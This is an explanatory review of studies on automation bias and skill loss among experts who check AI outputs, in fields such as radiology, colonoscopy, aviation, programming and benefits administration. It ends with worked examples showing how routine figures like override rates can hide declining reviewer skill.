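*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating these explanations. Nine radiologists, who did not know what the study was about, judged 20 brain scans twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On ten of the scans, the software had made errors of its own, marking at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

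Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 such features as certainly not an aneurysm, but with it they gave that rating to only 7. The three very experienced radiologists gave it to 19 both times. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be chance.

The trainees therefore dismissed these features as often as the specialists did when working alone. They seem to have lacked the confidence to stick to that judgement when the software contradicted it. They also gained the most from the software when it was right, finding 69% of the real aneurysms alone and 100% with it. The specialists found 94% alone and 97% with it. With only three people at each level, one radiologist's habits could account for much of the difference.

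Experts can feel pressure to accept a false alarm for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it.

An AI system can also fail to mark something that is there. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, even though they had the skill to find most of them. The experiment was small and contained more AI errors than readers would normally see. Still, many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they assumed that the developers had tuned the software for high sensitivity and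 worried little about what it might miss, an attitude that could produce this result.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's answer gives a doctor more to check than a mark on a scan does, because it may include a diagnosis, reasons for it and recommended tests. Sánchez suggests that checking such an answer takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis independently.

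*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

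Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with errors. Only three of that group's six recommendations contained errors, so its doctors probably scored below their average on those three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

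Medical degrees and a course in AI did not protect these doctors from AI errors. The trial doesn't show how much either one helped, because it was not designed to compare junior doctors with senior ones and, as Sánchez notes, it included nobody without the AI training.

Senior radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) showed much less automation bias than junior ones in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in which 20 residents assessed written breast-imaging cases accompanied by AI risk estimates. The senior residents' odds of automation bias were 0.09 times those of the junior residents. For example, if a junior resident followed half of the wrong estimates, a senior resident would follow about 8% of them. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller, and reading a description of a scan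 is easier than reading the scan.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Expertise may help partly by making outputs easier to verify, since a specialist can quickly check what a generalist would have to look up.

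Doctors do not always use the knowledge they have. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

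The traffic-light warnings did not give the right diagnosis, so the doctors still had to find it. Some doctors in the other group probably had enough knowledge to reject the wrong advice but did not question it. However, the models that generate the warnings may fail on the same unusual cases as ChatGPT.

Rare diseases are a harder test because few doctors have a clear expectation of the answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes doctors who diagnosed rare blood diseases from real admission records, then answered again after seeing a language model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. They did tend to rate biased responses less favourably, so they may have sensed a problem without being able to find the right answer. The confidence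 interval for the odds ratio is extremely wide, from about 6 to over 5,800. Some of the unchanged answers may also have been right already.

Some of this over-reliance would occur without AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Law, software and finance

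Experiments that compare experts with novices appear to be much rarer outside medicine. In software, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who oversee AI coding agents. These developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (automatic checks on small parts of a program). Both shortcuts save time and often work. But a test catches only the kinds of error that its author thought of, so developers who rely on tests instead of reading the code can miss other errors that they have the experience to find.

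The same paper cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Lawyers and financial analysts seem prone to this mistake because they work with well-written documents full of references. So far, the evidence in those fields is mostly individual cases, such as Rudge's discovery of the invented book in the Deloitte report. His case shows that an expert can catch such an error, but not how often experts miss one.

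### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that moderate familiarity with AI brings the most overconfidence. Their finding doesn't concern familiarity with the subject of the decision, so it doesn't show that a reviewer half-trained in that subject is worse than an untrained one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with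 programming and AI applications.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how much they know.

The curve is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may look. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often the right decision, but the curve counts good and bad changes together. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

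The experiment also roughly measured skill at the task itself, using five practice rounds with immediate feedback. People who did better in practice changed their answers slightly less often. Horowitz and Kahn used the practice score to measure self-confidence and did not test whether people with middling scores behaved differently from everyone else. Their results are therefore no reason to think moderate knowledge of lending would make a credit officer worse at overseeing a credit-scoring system.

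In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would produce. The cadets later changed their answer in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. They were also more discriminating, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested.

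Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. But the cadets also scored almost twice as high on knowledge of AI, and they took part three years later. The comparison can't show whether the cadets did better because they were better at identifying aircraft, knew more about AI, or had grown used to AI tools in the meantime.

### When the AI system outperforms the expert

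If an AI system is more accurate than the expert who checks it, the expert's corrections might do more harm than good. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

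Medical Economics reports the same pattern for people who double-check an AI system's work, and cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently made little use of GPT-4's good advice.

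Expertise may also make people more likely to reject correct advice from an AI. Medical Economics notes that people often distrust an algorithm after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Their distrust may help them catch more of the AI's errors, but it may also lead them to raise more false alarms.

But a system can be better than an expert on average and still make errors that she can catch. Suppose it decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. An expert working alone would get 100 wrong, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. She would be right on 45 of the 50 cases that the system gets wrong, and wrong on 95 of the 950 that it gets right. What happens next depends on how she handles these 140 disagreements:

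| What the expert does | System errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules the system whenever she disagrees | 45 | 95 | 100 |
| Investigates each disagreement and settles 80% of them correctly | 36 | 19 | 33 |

When the expert and the system disagree, the expert is right only about a third of the time, so overruling the system every time doubles the number of wrong decisions. If she instead rechecks the evidence each time they disagree, the final result is better than either could achieve alone. Settling a disagreement may take a further test or a colleague's opinion.

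As with two human checkers, the benefit depends on her making different mistakes from the system.

The total number of errors may also be the wrong measure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from synergy, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for synergy. A reviewer can reduce harm without achieving synergy if she catches a few cancers the AI missed but causes more unnecessary follow-up scans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary scan.

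Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If one case in 200 is non-routine, a system that gets 97% of routine cases right but only 40% of non-routine ones still averages almost 97%. An expert who gets 90% of both kinds right has a lower average but is right more than twice as often on the non-routine cases.

Large trials show that experts and AI can work well together on some tasks. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with over 105,000 participants that Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists contributed.

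The objection is strongest where developers have shown that a system works without a reviewer. Sánchez describes an AI system for diabetic eye disease that correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease and 90.7% of people without it, with no specialist checking its results. An organisation may do better to monitor the system's results on a bounded task like this than to have someone approve each one. It would need much more evidence before removing the expert from open-ended work with many non-routine cases.

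### Which errors require expertise

Whether expertise is necessary or sufficient depends on the error. Some errors, such as the hospital in Health City, don't require it at all.

Domain expertise also helps little when an error shows up only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw its alerts one patient at a time could not have noticed these error rates, however well they knew sepsis.

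People almost always need expertise to catch an output that is plausible but wrong in substance, such as a common diagnosis that doesn't quite fit the patient's history. A warning light or a second AI model can make a non-expert suspicious, but somebody still has to work out whether the suspicion is justified. Expertise is not enough to catch these errors, since very experienced radiologists misread over half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Experts also have to form their own view and keep to it when the system disagrees.

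Catching omissions takes the same knowledge but more effort, because nothing in the output prompts the expert to use that knowledge. She has to search the scan or file as thoroughly as she would without the AI system, which cancels much of the time savings the system was supposed to provide.

An expert can't catch an error that she would have made herself, because the wrong output matches what she expects. Only a person with different knowledge, a further test or the eventual outcome will reveal the error.

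## Whether expertise declines when AI does the routine work

The specialists in these experiments became skilled by doing the work themselves for years. When an AI system takes over the routine cases, experienced staff may lose their skills, and newcomers may never acquire them. The evidence that experienced staff lose skills comes mainly from colonoscopy and aviation, while the evidence about newcomers comes mostly from short experiments with programmers and online volunteers. Some of the results conflict, and none of the studies followed people who spent years checking an AI system's output.

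### A drop in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention, so it is a common measure of how well doctors perform the procedure. AI tools can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

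Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced one of these tools in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

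The comparison covered 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 doctors, 795 before the change and 648 after it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, although four of the doctors improved.

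The same centres had a detection rate of 25.3% with the AI switched on. That was better than the 22.4% they achieved without it in the same months, but no better than the 28.4% from before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI exaggerate how much the AI helps.

### Objections to the Polish study

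The study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to start using AI, and it had no comparison centre that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises objections published by Ahmad (2025) and others: the patients before and after AI was introduced differed, the study did not report withdrawal times, it included only 19 doctors, and its secondary outcomes did not decline significantly.

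The patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. The adjustment was fairly crude, since it sorted patients into only two age bands, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

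The objection about withdrawal time is harder to answer. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and a doctor who hurries sees less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. They report that the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. If busier doctors spent less time on each patient, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill.

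The secondary outcomes are less of a problem for the study than they may seem. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, in line with the fall in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant, but the measure varies more from patient to patient, which makes a real change harder to detect. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, but they were so rare, at about six per 100 colonoscopies, that the study could have missed quite a large change. The doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, or nothing they would have found before.

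Another possibility is that some centres had unusually good results in the first period and returned to normal in the second. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean.

Their main defence is that they adjusted for the known differences between patients and compared two short periods. They argue that doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. In a later reply to three letters, they described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They did not address withdrawal time or the secondary outcomes in that reply. Sánchez also concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

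Even if AI did cause the drop, lack of practice may not be the reason. The 19 doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than in the first. People with 28 years of experience seem unlikely to forget how to find adenomas while still practising that often. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen may still have the skill to search it, and may start again once she realises she has stopped.

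### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

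| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase for inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Their higher rate after using AI almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, so there was no clear evidence that the doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill.

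The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the six points seen in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. Inexperienced doctors also improve with practice, and their last phase came on average nearly two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

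The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill, but it would still be a problem for a clinic that uses AI every day and relies on its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

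Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI held steady and that doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. But many other things can improve a doctor's performance over three years, so the study cannot show that AI was responsible.

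### What pilots forget

Aviation has a longer record, because airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested such pilots in a simulator. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) report that the pilots had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. According to Margondai and colleagues, the pilots had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

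These are the skills a reviewer needs most. A pilot who can still fly the aircraft by hand may struggle to work out which instrument is wrong. Similarly, a credit officer might remember how to fill in every part of a loan assessment but struggle to see why an unusual applicant's accounts don't add up.

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of studies on how unused skills fade suggests that this pattern is not specific to flying. As Gan and Gan summarise it, skills decayed faster on cognitive tasks and tasks that call for accuracy than on physical ones. Almost all reviewing of AI output is cognitive work that calls for accuracy. However, the meta-analysis concerned skills people had stopped using, whereas a reviewer who reads AI-drafted assessments all day still uses some of hers. It also predates current AI systems, so it gives no rate of decline that an organisation could apply to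 its reviewers.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot lines the aircraft up with the runway without the autopilot. According to Gan and Gan, recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying.

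Both studies compared pilots with different amounts of practice, and neither changed how much the pilots practised. Pilots who are good at manual flying may choose to do more of it, which would produce the same pattern. Still, given what Arthur and colleagues found about unused skills, recent practice is the more likely explanation for at least part of the difference. Some regulators already require recent practice.

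### Learning a new skill with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learn something new when an AI can do it for them. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

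The quiz tested whether participants could find errors in code, read code and explain the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to oversee AI-written code. They left out code writing, where an AI query or web search can easily fix small mistakes. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

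The engineers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin believe is why they learned more. A person who asks the AI to fix every error completes the task but gets little practice at diagnosing errors.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
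|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

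The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. They were also faster than everyone except the people who had the AI write everything. So using AI doesn't have to prevent learning, at least if a person still does the thinking.

But participants chose their own way of using the assistant, and the groups were very small. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so an organisation that told all its trainees to ask conceptual questions might see a smaller benefit. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it does not show what people would remember a month later or how well they would do after a year of using Trio with AI. And although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The effect might be different for people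 entirely new to programming.

Other experiments found similar effects. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science, but the consultants did less well once they lost access to it. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version of the AI that acted more like a tutor partly reduced the harm.

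### Giving up sooner without AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that even 10 to 15 minutes of AI help can affect how people work afterwards. In three randomised experiments, adults in the US solved problems, some with a chatbot that had the answers and gave them on request. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

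In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. This comparison was flawed because the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

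A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The difference shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could have been chance.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. As with the programmers, participants chose how to use the AI. The first test showed no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

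The experiments do not show the loss of an established skill, because these participants could already do simple fractions and cannot have forgotten how in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just worked through a long series of similar problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while many of those with AI had skipped this practice. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort than before.

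If that happens at work, a reviewer could become less thorough before she becomes less skilled. She may still know how to check a summary against a 40-page file but stop at page ten. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might wear off within hours. It might also build up over months of daily use, but nobody has tested that in this way.

### Evidence that AI can preserve or build skill

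Some doctors seem to do better after learning with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the independent work of doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally. They report that AI in early training improved the quality of later colonoscopies. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. It still shows that a trainee who learns with AI will not necessarily end up worse.

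Trainees may learn more from an AI tool that marks polyps than from a chatbot that supplies answers. A trainee sees the mark and the polyp together, decides whether the mark is right and removes the polyp herself, so she gets hundreds of examples of what to look for. The engineers who had the AI write all their code got a finished program and had much less reason to study how it worked.

Older technologies have often turned out to be less harmful than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' problem-solving and their skill with mathematical operations. Another meta-analysis, of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, linked the use of technology with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This link may partly reflect that people in good mental health find it easier to use technology.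 It also concerns general mental decline rather than specific skills, such as an accountant's ability to spot a misclassified payment.

Calculators are a closer comparison, but they take over only the arithmetic. A pupil still has to decide what to calculate and judge whether the answer makes sense. Margondai and colleagues note that current AI systems can take over that reasoning too, and they consider it an open question whether generative AI will follow the pattern of earlier tools.

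### Whether losing a skill matters

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, argue that a drop in unaided performance is not always a reason for alarm. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. A doctor who leaves some of the searching for polyps to AI might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots.

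The argument is sound for skills that no one needs any more. A programmer who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up in seconds. But van de Sande and colleagues add that reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing, degraded or misleading. This exception covers most of a reviewer's job. A doctor who relies on AI to find polyps stops practising the skill she needs to notice the ones it misses.

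An organisation can test the argument for each skill by asking whether an error could get through if reviewers lost that skill. A credit officer can safely forget how to calculate monthly repayments by hand if another reliable program checks the figures. If she forgets how to tell a failing business from a seasonal one, she may approve a loan that the AI has scored wrongly. AI can also save doctors time that they don't use for anything more useful, and the Polish study did not measure what they did with their attention.

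### The studies compared

The Polish and aviation studies concern skills that people already had. Shen and Tamkin studied failure to learn a new one. Liu and colleagues studied a case between these two, measuring how missed practice and reduced effort affected a skill that most participants already had.

| Study | Design | Finding | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison, 19 experienced doctors, 1,443 unaided colonoscopies | Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Whether AI caused the drop, or whether skill or attention declined |
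| Pedersen and colleagues | Three phases in fixed order, 13 doctors, 5,013 colonoscopies | No significant change after AI use ended | That there was no modest loss, or how doctors perform while still using AI on other days |
| Okumura and colleagues | Observation over three years | Detection without AI held steady | Whether AI or other experience maintained it |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Retrospective comparison of six doctors | Better later performance after training with AI | Whether the doctors differed in other ways |
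| Casner and colleagues | Airline pilots in a simulator | Manual control held up better than the thinking behind it | How fast a reviewer's judgement fades |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | 126 airline pilots, one manual approach | Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience | That more practice would have improved a given pilot |
| Arthur and colleagues | Meta-analysis of unused skills | Cognitive and accuracy-based skills decayed faster than physical ones | What happens to skills that people use only partly |
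| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised experiment, 52 engineers | Quiz score of 50% after learning with AI, 67% without | Longer-term learning, or which way of using AI causes better learning |
| Liu and colleagues | Three randomised experiments, 1,222 adults recruited | Fewer problems solved after losing AI help | Whether the effect lasts or builds up |

### What an organisation may infer about its own staff

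The Polish and Norwegian studies both measured how well doctors search for polyps without AI, not how often they catch an AI system's errors. An organisation therefore cannot assume from the six-point drop in Poland that its own reviewers have lost as much skill, or from the Norwegian result that they have lost none. Someone who has become worse at unaided work will probably miss more of an AI system's errors, but a reviewer whose skill is undiminished can still defer to a wrong output.

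The evidence gives an organisation reason to distrust seniority as a sign of current skill. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and among pilots recent practice mattered more than total flying time. Suppose a bank has used AI credit scores since 2022. One of its credit officers assessed loans herself for 15 years before that, and another joined in 2023 and has mostly approved scores. The first may be out of practice, especially with unusual applications, while the second may never have learned to assess them. Their job titles and training certificates could be identical, and the studies don't show which of them would do worse today.

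The bank can learn more by asking how many loans each officer has recently decided before seeing the score, and how she works when she can see it. An officer who writes down her own view first and then looks for the reason behind any difference is still practising. One who reads the score and looks for reasons to agree with it gets much less practice from the same number of cases. Few organisations are likely to have these figures. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 US government auditors found that even the Federal Aviation Administration was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

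A bank that has not yet introduced its AI system can still measure how well its staff assess loans on their own, and compare that with their performance later. If it uses its ordinary records, the comparison will face the same objections as the study by Budzyń and colleagues, since the mix of applicants and the workload may change along with the technology. The bank will also need many cases. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 1,376 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change of five percentage points, and few teams of reviewers decide that many comparable cases without AI in a few months.

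## Why routine performance figures hide a loss of expertise

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers without AI has to judge them by figures it already collects, such as the accuracy of final decisions, how many outputs reviewers change and how much training they have had. Reviewers can lose much of their ability to catch errors in unusual cases while these figures barely change, and some figures may even improve.

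### A hypothetical benefits office

In a hypothetical office that decides claims for housing and family benefits, an AI system drafts 10,000 decisions a month, and a reviewer approves or corrects each one. Of these, 9,500 are routine, such as a claim from a tenant with one employer and a fixed rent. The AI gets 1% of them wrong, or 95 cases. The other 500 are non-routine, such as a claim from someone who has seasonal income from self-employment and shares the care of a child with a former partner abroad. The AI gets 20% of these wrong, or 100 cases, so 5% of the cases produce more than half of the errors.

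At first, the reviewers catch 90% of the routine errors and 80% of the non-routine ones. In this simplified example, they never reject a correct draft. In an average month they miss 9.5 routine errors and 20 non-routine ones, and 99.7% of the office's final decisions are right.

A few years later, the reviewers who used to work out unusual claims themselves have left or are out of practice. The current team still catches 90% of the routine errors but only 30% of the non-routine ones. It misses 70 non-routine errors a month instead of 20, and final accuracy is 99.2%.

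People with unusual claims are much worse off, because the office now gets one in seven of their decisions wrong, up from one in 25. But these claims are such a small share of the total that the fall in their accuracy, from 96% to 86%, lowers the overall figure by only half a percentage point. A manager who sees a drop that small over several years will probably not be alarmed, and an office with a 99% target would still meet it.

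The drop from 80% to 30% is an assumption, and a smaller loss would be even harder to see. Plans for real benefit systems also rest on assumptions about reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a simulation of AI-assisted review in the main US food-assistance programme. The researchers assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors the AI flagged, and also tried 60% and 100%. They did not measure how many errors actual reviewers would correct.

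### What a falling override rate means

The manager of the benefits office would not normally know that final accuracy was 99.2%, because somebody would first have to find the errors the reviewers missed. She does know the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject. It falls from 1.66% to 1.16% as reviewers lose their skill.

The override rate would fall by the same amount if the reviewers had kept their skill and the AI had improved. Suppose a new version gets 7.5% of non-routine cases wrong, which is 37.5 errors a month. Reviewers who still catch 80% of those errors would catch 30. The team that lost its skill also catches 30, but out of 100 errors.

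| Average month | Skilled reviewers, original AI | Less skilled reviewers, original AI | Skilled reviewers, improved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors caught (of 95) | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Non-routine errors the AI makes | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Non-routine errors caught | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 1.66% | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 29.5 | 79.5 | 17 |
| Final accuracy | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

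The manager can't distinguish the two later situations by looking at non-routine cases separately, because reviewers override 6% of them in both, down from 16%. If the supplier has just announced a better model, the manager may well take the drop as proof that the new model works.

A steady override rate can also mislead. Suppose the less skilled reviewers become unsure of themselves and start rejecting 50 correct drafts a month, about one in 200. The override rate returns to 1.66%, but the office still sends out all 79.5 wrong decisions and now spoils or delays 50 good ones. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating a high correction rate as proof of good oversight and recommends reading it alongside reviews of individual cases.

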